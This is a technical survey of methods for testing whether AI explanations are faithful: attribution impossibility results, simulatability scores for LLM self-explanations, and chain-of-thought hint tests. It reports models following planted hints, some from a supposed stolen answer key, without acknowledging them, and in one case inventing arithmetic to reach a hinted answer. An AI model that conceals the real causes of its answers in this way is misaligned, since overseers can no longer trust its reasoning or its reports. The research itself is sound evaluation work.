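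*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of attribution methods can be no better than guessing for this purpose. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete attributions add up to the model's output minus its output on a baseline input, or minus its average output if there are several baseline inputs. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature a score that depends only on that feature's function.

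Consider two models that predict the probability of approval from income alone, with straight lines between the points listed:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% |
| $40,000 | 60% | 80% |
| $50,000 | 70% | 70% |
| $60,000 | 80% | 60% |
| $100,000 | 80% | 80% |

An applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. Both models give the applicant a probability of 70% and have an average output of 58%, so income's Shapley value is 0.12 in both. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $0 gives income 0.70 in both. But an extra $5,000 would raise the applicant's probability to 75% under Model A and lower it to 65% under Model B. If other features were added as separate terms, the attributions still wouldn't distinguish the models, because those features' scores would also be the same in both.

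Now suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether a higher income would help. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "no" when the true answer is no. In the theorem, both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. A person who ignores the attributions and answers "yes" with probability $q$ has a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$, which add up to 1. A rule that sees only the attributions has to treat Models A and B alike, so it can't do better. For complete and linear methods, the theorem gives

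$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain both Model A and Model B, which takes only a few bends in a curve. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, so that the model's behaviour far away can offset its behaviour nearby. If all baseline incomes lay evenly between $40,000 and $50,000, income's Shapley value would be +0.05 in Model A and −0.05 in Model B, and its sign would reveal the direction.

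The attributions in the example are exact, so more computing time or baseline data would not help. A different limit applies when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Are real models as rich as the theorem allows?

One reply is that banks don't use models like Model B. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often trained models behave this way. A bank could also rule out Model B by building a model in which a higher income never lowers the approval probability, but then no one would need an attribution to know the direction of income's effect.

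Limits on how abruptly a model can change are more useful. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient also correctly separates the two models, with slopes of +1 and −1 percentage points per $1,000. But Günther and colleagues prove that it gives no reliable information about other inputs if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, since the model could reverse direction right next to the applicant. A known limit on how fast the slope changes makes the gradient informative, though few users know such a limit for the model used to assess them. For example, if the slope under Model A's successor were +1 point per $1,000 at the applicant's income and could change by at most 0.1 points for each further $1,000, any raise of less than $20,000 would certainly help.

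Comparing several people's attributions can also help if the model is additive, meaning a sum of single-feature functions. Applicants with an income of $55,000 would have Shapley values of 0.17 under Model A and 0.07 under Model B, and comparing these with 0.12 shows the direction of income's effect in each model. This comparison is unreliable when features interact. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to the one in question, SHAP values for age rose with age, but increasing that patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. Other features' scores can also change with age, which a plot of age's scores doesn't show.

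As a remedy, they propose that the provider vary the age of each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, run the model and record how the prediction changes. The card then shows the largest and smallest changes alongside the SHAP values. If those two changes are far apart, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age. The card avoids the theorem's limit because it includes results from running the model on altered inputs and so doesn't rely on attributions alone.

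### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once someone has defined the task precisely, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complicated attribution methods. In the income example, a single query at $55,000 distinguishes Model A from Model B. For a broader claim, the tester can reuse the calculation from the planted-feature tests. If 59 random raises of up to $10,000 all increase the approval probability, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such raises fail to do so. This holds however rich the model class is, but it requires query access, which outside auditors may lack.

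The theorem does not apply to the hypothesis tests either, because they also run the model on new inputs instead of interpreting finished scores. However, they only show how the model responds to the replacements they use. With replacement incomes spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, the IRT's p-value for the applicant would be about 0.50 under Model A and 0.35 under Model B. The test would not find income important in either model, although income is the only feature, and it would not show whether a raise would increase or lower the output. With replacements between $50,000 and $60,000, the p-value would be 1 under Model A, where every raise increases the output, and close to 0 under Model B, where every raise lowers it.

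## Written rationales judged by how well they predict the model

An attribution scores a fixed list of features, so a tester always knows what to mask or replace, but a written rationale has no such list. If a language model rejects a loan application and writes "the applicant's finances look fragile", the sentence could refer to debts, savings, missed payments or all three.

The answer and the rationale can also change between runs, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, write the answer to a prompt $X$ as $Y = f(X, U_Y)$ and the explanation as $Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)$. The two $U$ terms stand for everything else that affects the text, including this randomness. Suppose a model approves each of two nearly identical applicants in 90% of runs. If a tester runs it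 once on each, the two decisions will differ 18% of the time by chance. The tester may then wrongly conclude that the rationale left out a decisive difference between the applicants.

### Deletion tests for highlighted text

Older tests avoid the first problem by considering only highlighted passages. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets of texts with human highlights and proposed two measures of faithfulness. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original prediction on text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when the tester deletes them:

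$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r).$$

If deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's probability that a film review is positive from 90% to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.6. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the highlighted words, and a smaller drop is better. The two measures can conflict, as they do for the spam filter that flags either of two words, and both depend on how the model reacts to text with words removed. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and don't favour any one metric.

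ERASER also measures how much a model's highlights overlap with human ones, but only as a test of plausibility. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For "neither" pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence. A model that relied on the first sentence would therefore score lower for highlighting the words it used.

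### Predicting the answer to a related question

For free text, a tester can instead measure how much a rationale helps a reader predict the model's other answers, as it should if it accurately describes how the model decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a score for self-explanations, the rationales a model writes for its own answers.

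In their test, a language model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then predicts what the first model will answer about a similar patient. The observer makes one prediction after seeing only the original question and answer, and another after also seeing the explanation. The researchers run the first model on the similar patient to find out which predictions were right. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

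$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised observers' prediction accuracy from 72.5% to about 82.1%, cutting their errors by about 35%. This is a net figure, because some explanations turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets. Six contain records of people, and the tasks are to predict heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, income, whether an employee will quit, and whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. In the six datasets of records, the related question was another real record that differed in at most two features. The results below are averages over five observers:

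| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG (95% interval) | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% (9.1–13.0) | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% (15.4–19.5) | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% (33.5–37.7) | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% (32.6–37.4) | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% (32.3–37.2) | 7.7% |
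| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% (25.6–30.8) | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% (26.1–30.7) | 7.8% |

Explanations helped on average for all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest models had the lowest scores, but size and score were not clearly related among the proprietary models.

The last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An explanation can meet the definition even if all five observers would also have been wrong without it, so some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather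 than misleading.

Averages over seven datasets also hide large differences between them. Scores averaged 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%), so its explanations clearly made predictions worse there.

### A guarantee for the gain in accuracy

Every case in this test has a correct label, the model's own answer to the related question, so an accuracy-style guarantee applies. Give each case a score of 1 if the explanation corrects the observer's prediction, −1 if it spoils it and 0 if it makes no difference. The average score is the gain $A_1 - A_0$. Because scores range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, Langford's cruder formula for an error rate needs a factor of 2:

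$$\text{margin} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 7,000 independent cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.2 percentage points. The formula also works when each case's score is an average over several observers. For GPT-5.2's gain of about 9.6 points, the formula gives a range from 6.3 to 12.8. Mayne and colleagues report a narrower interval, 8.9 to 10.3, calculated by repeatedly resampling their results. Their cases were not fully independent, because the same record could appear in several pairs. To get the guarantee, a tester could draw original questions at random and use each record only once.

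The guarantee covers the average gain for these observers on related questions chosen this way, not individual explanations. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

Randomness in the model's answers doesn't invalidate the interval, but it lowers the highest possible score. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs, nobody can predict a single run correctly more than 80% of the time. To measure this, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always predicts the most common answer. That score was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' actual scores were about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

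A rationale can even lose credit for describing the randomness accurately. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. That explanation may have been faithful, but it doesn't help an observer predict the next choice.

### How the score depends on the observer

When Qwen 3 32B was the observer, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. Part of this difference may be due to the sample, because Gemini 3 Flash made only about a sixth as many predictions. But a better observer can also work out more from the question and answer alone, which leaves less for the explanation to add. The five observers mostly agreed on which models' explanations helped more, so the ranking of models is more reliable than any single score. All five observers were AI models, and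 a rejected applicant might learn more or less from the same text.

The observers also predicted changes that didn't happen, which inflates the gain from explanations. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Mayne and colleagues count this drop as a benefit of explanations, but a vague rationale that merely makes the answer sound firm could have the same effect without containing any information about which features mattered. Comparing the results with an observer who always predicts "no change" would help separate the effect of such information from the effect of sounding firm.

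The score also depends on the choice of related questions. In a separate experiment with Qwen 3 32B, the score fell as the researchers raised the maximum number of features that could differ between related records from one to three to five. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, with related questions written by a language model, Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. A tester can therefore get very different figures for the same model, each with a valid interval.

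Drawing the questions from real records keeps them realistic, but correlated features can hide errors in the rationales. Suppose a lending model relies on job title, but its rationales cite income instead. Because people with well-paid jobs usually have high incomes, a reader who believes the rationales will often predict correctly. The test can reveal the mistake only through pairs of records in which one feature changes and the other stays the same.

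### Explanations written by a different model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behavior, even one unrelated to that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, from 35.0% to 33.2%. The intervals for the difference excluded zero in all five families.

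Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is real but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the substitute explanations achieved roughly nine tenths of the original score, so a score of 35% can't mean that 35% of an explanation's content is specific to the model that wrote it. The shared part may still be faithful, since two models may reach the same answer for the same reasons. The substitutes came from other models explaining their own answers. The comparison did not include explanations from an outsider who had studied thousands of the original model's answers, which would be a stronger competitor.

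### Testing the metrics on edited models

The predictive test is one of many metrics for written rationales, and these metrics can give different results. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Zaman and Srivastava, reports that many reasoning texts marked unfaithful by a test with planted hints were faithful according to other metrics. For some models, this was true of more than half of the marked texts. To find out which metrics to trust, a tester needs explanations whose faithfulness is already known.

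Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such explanations by editing the facts stored in a model, much as other researchers plant features in training data. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to store the false claim that she is a researcher, and another copy to store the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in which it gives the faithful one the higher score. Ties count as half, so random scores would give 0.5.

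There are three tasks besides fact-checking. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy of the model can rely on both cities being capitals, while the other has learned different capitals and can rely only on the cities being in those countries. In the counting task, the edits move objects between categories without changing the count. If a countertop becomes a fruit and a grape becomes furniture, a list of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit still contains two fruits. The last task requires several steps of reasoning. One example is deciding whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, after an edit that gives Genghis Khan seven or eleven children.

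Four of the metrics alter the explanation and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. They cut the text short, replace it with dots, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. Paraphrasing should change little if the explanation is faithful, and the other three should change a lot. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words contribute to the answer and to the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller model to predict the answer. These are the scores for two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with CC-SHAP applied to reasoning written before the answer:

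| Metric | Facts: Qwen | Facts: Gemma | Analogy: Qwen | Analogy: Gemma | Counting: Qwen | Counting: Gemma | Several steps: Qwen | Several steps: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with dots | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Cut short | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
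| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Replacing the text with dots worked best overall and was the only method to score significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Even so, its lowest score, 0.585 on the 200 questions that need several steps, has a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.65. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether the answer changed, rather than the size of the drop, the method's score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50.

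Simulatability's poor results don't carry over to the test by Mayne and colleagues. In the simulatability test, the observer predicts the answer to the original question, and both explanations point to the same answer, so ties are almost inevitable. If the observer had to predict the answer to "Is Rihanna a researcher?", the two explanations would lead to different predictions.

### Did the edits change the reasoning?

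All these scores are meaningful only if each edited model answers for the intended reason. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by measuring how surprising each explanation was to the edited model. The faithful explanation should be less surprising than the unfaithful one, and it was in nearly all pairs in the fact-checking task and in fewer in the counting and multi-step tasks. In the analogy task, it was less surprising in under half the pairs, probably because the models had learned the capitals too well for the edit to override them. A metric that scores the supposedly unfaithful explanation higher may then be right, so neither CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma nor its 0.32 for Qwen shows how good the metric is.

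In the main experiments, the edit was a sentence in the prompt that stated the new fact. This weakens the check because an explanation that repeats the sentence will be unsurprising whether or not the model used the fact to answer. The fact-checking task offers better evidence because a successful edit changes the answer from "yes" to "no". In the other three tasks, the answer should stay the same, so it can't show whether the edit worked.

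A second editing method, which changes the model's weights, passed the check more often on analogies and counting but much less often on fact-checking. The main experiments used explanations that the researchers had constructed to state the edited fact outright. Qwen's own explanations often did not reflect the edit in the analogy and counting tasks. The scores therefore show how well the metrics work on unusually clear explanations.

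### Are these metrics suitable for self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness metrics are unreliable. They note that answers vary between runs and that tiny changes to a prompt, such as a missing comma, can alter the answer. A model may also ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. For example, it may still classify a review as positive or negative after a tester deletes every word that expresses an opinion. They recommend also judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, although they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

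These objections are strong against ERASER's deletion measures and against metrics that corrupt the explanation. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the scores depended on how dots replaced the text. The objections are weaker against the predictive test, which Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss. It uses real records instead of damaged text, and repeated runs showed that randomness explains only part of the errors. Mayne and colleagues also tried three descriptions of the model's role in the prompt, such as "physician" and "cardiologist". Qwen 3 32B's scores on three datasets stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%, with overlapping intervals. Because the prompts differed only in that description, the result doesn't rule out sensitivity to other changes.

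Herrewijnen and colleagues make a more basic claim, that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers. The small advantage of self-explanations over substitutes is some evidence against this. Cheah and colleagues found more when they inserted words into questions and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict which insertions would change their own answers. The correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from near zero to over 0.66. The models may have learned which kinds of words matter without observing their own processing, but they had the information a faithful explanation needs. They still seldom mentioned the influential words when they explained their answers.

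A second kind of training rewarded the models for mentioning an inserted word when, and only when, it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on question sets that the training hadn't used. The improvement transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Training on random words somewhat improved Llama 3.1 8B on inserted user opinions, but training on opinions didn't improve it on random words, and Qwen 3 8B showed no transfer in either direction. A high score on one kind of insertion is therefore weak evidence about how a model will explain the influence of another.

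## Chain-of-thought: published rates of unfaithfulness

The usual test of a chain-of-thought also adds something to the question and checks whether the model mentions it. Researchers often reduce the outcome to a single rate, such as 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The accuracy of these rates matters because many people treat the reasoning text as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought. In 217 of them, the central claims depended on the text reflecting the model's actual computation.

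### How the hint test works

A tester asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used six kinds of hint. If the wrong option was B, the hint could be a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B, that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation, or that B came from the automated grading system or a stolen answer key. The other two kinds marked B as the answer in a metadata field or moved the wrong option to first place.

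A case counts as influenced if the model changes its answer and the new answer is the hinted option. The faithfulness rate is then

$$\frac{\text{influenced cases in which the chain-of-thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}.$$

If a hint moves 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 78 of them, the rate is 39%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team arranged the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25%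 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

The hint plays the same role as a planted feature, because the tester knows what caused the answer to change. The test only requires editing the prompt, so it also works on models that are already in use. However, an answer can change by chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that models first got wrong and then got right after a hint. When asked again without the hint, the models solved 59% of these problems. If a tenth of the changes in a hint test happened by chance, a model that reported every real influence, and no others, would score only 90%.

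Young reduced this problem by turning off random word choice and hinting only at wrong options. *CRoS* (2026) goes further by including only questions that the model first answered correctly and by making them open-ended, so that an answer is unlikely to match the hint by chance.

### One set of answers, three rates

The measured rate also depends on how one decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, compared three methods on the same 10,276 influenced cases from 12 models. A keyword search for phrases such as "professor suggested" gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. A pipeline that passes any text without a keyword match to a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the sole judge of every text gave 69.7%.

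The sampling error in these figures is small. For Sonnet's rate, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.697 \times 0.303}{10{,}276}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 percentage points either way, and for the pipeline's rate it is 0.7 points. But the two rates are 12.9 points apart. A hundred times as many cases would shrink the margins to less than 0.1 points and leave the gap as it is. Whatever the true rate is for these cases, at least one of the two classifiers misses it by 6.4 points or more. This is a minimum for the validity error, and both classifiers could be much further off.

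The margins are somewhat too narrow, because Young used the same 498 questions for every model and hint, so the cases aren't independent. But even if all the cases from one question carried only as much information as a single case, the margin would be roughly 4 points. Young's keyword rates for the individual hints average 81.9%, but the published overall rate is 74.4%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. The pipeline's and Sonnet's figures are consistent.

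The gap depends heavily on the type of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Gap (points) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 | 0.06 |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| Grading system | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 0.42 |

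Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the classifiers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall rate but assigned its labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the professor hint, the classifiers agreed on 56.5% of cases and chance would give 53.7%, so kappa is $0.028/0.463 \approx 0.06$.

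That value makes the disagreement look more random than it is. Only the pipeline found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. With overall rates of 97.3% and 53.9%, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064. The classifiers disagree mainly because they apply different standards. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and arrives at B as well. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. According to Young, the pipeline's panel had the same instructions as Sonnet, so much of the gap comes from texts that matched a keyword and never reached the panel.

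The choice of classifier can also reverse a comparison between models. With the pipeline, Young found that Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models, at 98.9%, and OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth, at 71.9%. With Sonnet, OLMo was third at 81.0% and Qwen was seventh at 68.3%. The sampling margins on these four figures are below 3 points, so each classifier gives a statistically clear ranking of the two models, but a tester who used only one classifier could not tell whether its ranking was right.

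DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline and 74.8% with Sonnet, compared with 39% in the test by Chen and colleagues. The classifier explains only part of this difference, since Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the tests. The result also depends on whether the tester reads the reasoning or the final answer. Across the 12 models, Young found hint-related keywords in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

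### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A tester who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates this from a sample that people have labelled as well. Let $q_1$ be the share of real acknowledgements that the judge recognises, and $q_0$ the share of texts without one that it correctly rejects. If the judge finds an acknowledgement in a share $p$ of all texts, the corrected rate, as given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

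$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If Sonnet recognised 90% of real acknowledgements and rejected 80% of the other texts, its 69.7% would be corrected to 71%. If it instead recognised 80% and rejected 90%, the corrected rate would be 85%. Young had no human labels, so nobody can tell which correction is closer. Labels would add some uncertainty too, because errors in them carry over into the corrected rate, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

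A corrected interval would bound how often these models acknowledge these hints. It could be read as a bound on unfaithfulness only if three more conditions held. First, the tester would have to know that the hint caused every counted change; the rate would then be the causal recall for these hints. Second, the hints would have to resemble whatever influences the model in ordinary use. Third, leaving out the hint would have to make a chain of thought unfaithful, which some researchers dispute.

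### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argued in December 2025 that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the influenced texts did not acknowledge the hint. They then looked for other signs that these texts reflected the models' reasoning.

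One check was to replace the chain of thought with dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so in those cases the model had needed the text. Another check was to make the model unlearn individual steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

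They also generated 128 texts per question to see whether the hint would appear if the model had more chances to mention it. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 texts acknowledged the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two models. With hints in metadata or in visual markers, extra attempts made little difference. But the 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model acknowledges the hint in only 13.4% of its texts, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 is already

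$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{16} \approx 0.90.$$

A user normally sees one text, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

The best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted option when the model sees question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $c_h$ be the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. The indirect effect is

$$p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

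The model gets the reasoning it wrote under the hint's influence, but not the hint itself. With the professor hint, the effect of this reasoning was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, and often about as large as the direct effect of adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. So the reasoning helped determine the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already fixed.

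A misleading text can have an indirect effect too. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model worked backwards from the hint and invented arithmetic that led to 4. If it later read this derivation without the hint, it would probably answer 4 again, although the derivation does not disclose that the answer came from the hint. Barez and colleagues require a faithful text to influence the answer and to disclose all of its critical causes. Zaman and Srivastava's experiments show that many texts meet the first requirement but not the second. Disclosure also matters for a bank, since a rejection letter that omits the principal reason is inadequate even if everything in it is true.

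Zaman and Srivastava used a poor judge. Only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of all real acknowledgements. However, they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the first two checks on texts without any of the hint's keywords.

### Wrong answers and difficult questions

The faithfulness rate also depends on which questions the tester includes. Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 reasoning texts that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The annotators marked 233 of the 514 texts with wrong answers as unfaithful (45%), and 107 of the 789 with correct answers (14%). If two models both had these rates, one that was right 90% of the time would be unfaithful on 17% of questions overall, and one that was right 60% of the time would be unfaithful on 26%.

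Angdembay and colleagues then tested whether automatic metrics could pick out the unfaithful texts. Each metric's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On correct answers, three of the metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67, but two of them only after the researchers reversed their direction. On wrong answers, which accounted for 69% of the unfaithful texts, no metric was detectably better than guessing. A language model acting as judge did better, scoring 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

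These results come from one collection of texts, and the intervals are wide enough that modest success on wrong answers remains possible. The labels may also be unreliable. Annotators may have been more inclined to call a text unfaithful when its answer was wrong, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) raises the familiar objection that people may be unable to judge faithfulness at all.

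Hint tests have a similar problem with questions that are too hard for the model, because a model that can't answer a question has more reason to follow a hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. It compared simple hints, which stated the wrong option, with complex hints, which the model had to work out. An example of a complex hint is $(X + D) \bmod 4$, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, counting from zero. The result is $26 \bmod 4 = 2$, which means option C.

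For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the screening roughly halved how often the model followed complex hints and hardly affected how often it followed simple ones. A lower follow rate can alter a published result even if the model acknowledges the same share of the hints it follows. Suppose a model follows a hint on 40% of questions and conceals it in half of those cases. Concealed hints then affect 20% of all questions. If screening halves the follow rate and the model still conceals half of the hints it follows, the figure drops to 10%. Across the 11 models that Dhoot and colleagues tested, the follow rate and the concealment rate were not significantly correlated, so neither can be used as a proxy for the other.

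### Deleting one step at a time

Other measures avoid hints and acknowledgements altogether. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time and ask the model for its answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that give the original answer when the model sees only that sentence of the reasoning. They combine the two as

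$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}),$$

where 1 means that every sentence matters and none is enough alone. These are some of their results for 16 models:

| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | Arithmetic: necessity | Arithmetic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
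| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The sampling error is again small. With 500 texts and a rate near zero, the 95% Wilson interval, an approximate alternative to the exact interval, runs from 0% to about 0.7%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the reasoning of most of these models is decorative.

The low figures have another explanation. In both tests, the model still sees the original review or problem, so it can solve the task again. A model that really did work through its steps may give the same answer after losing one. Reasoning can also contain two independent routes to the answer, just as a message with both "prize" and "lottery" triggers the spam filter twice. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes, which is absurd. But by their own inequality, necessity is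 at most $1/k$ when there are $k$ routes. A necessity of 0.1% therefore means at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

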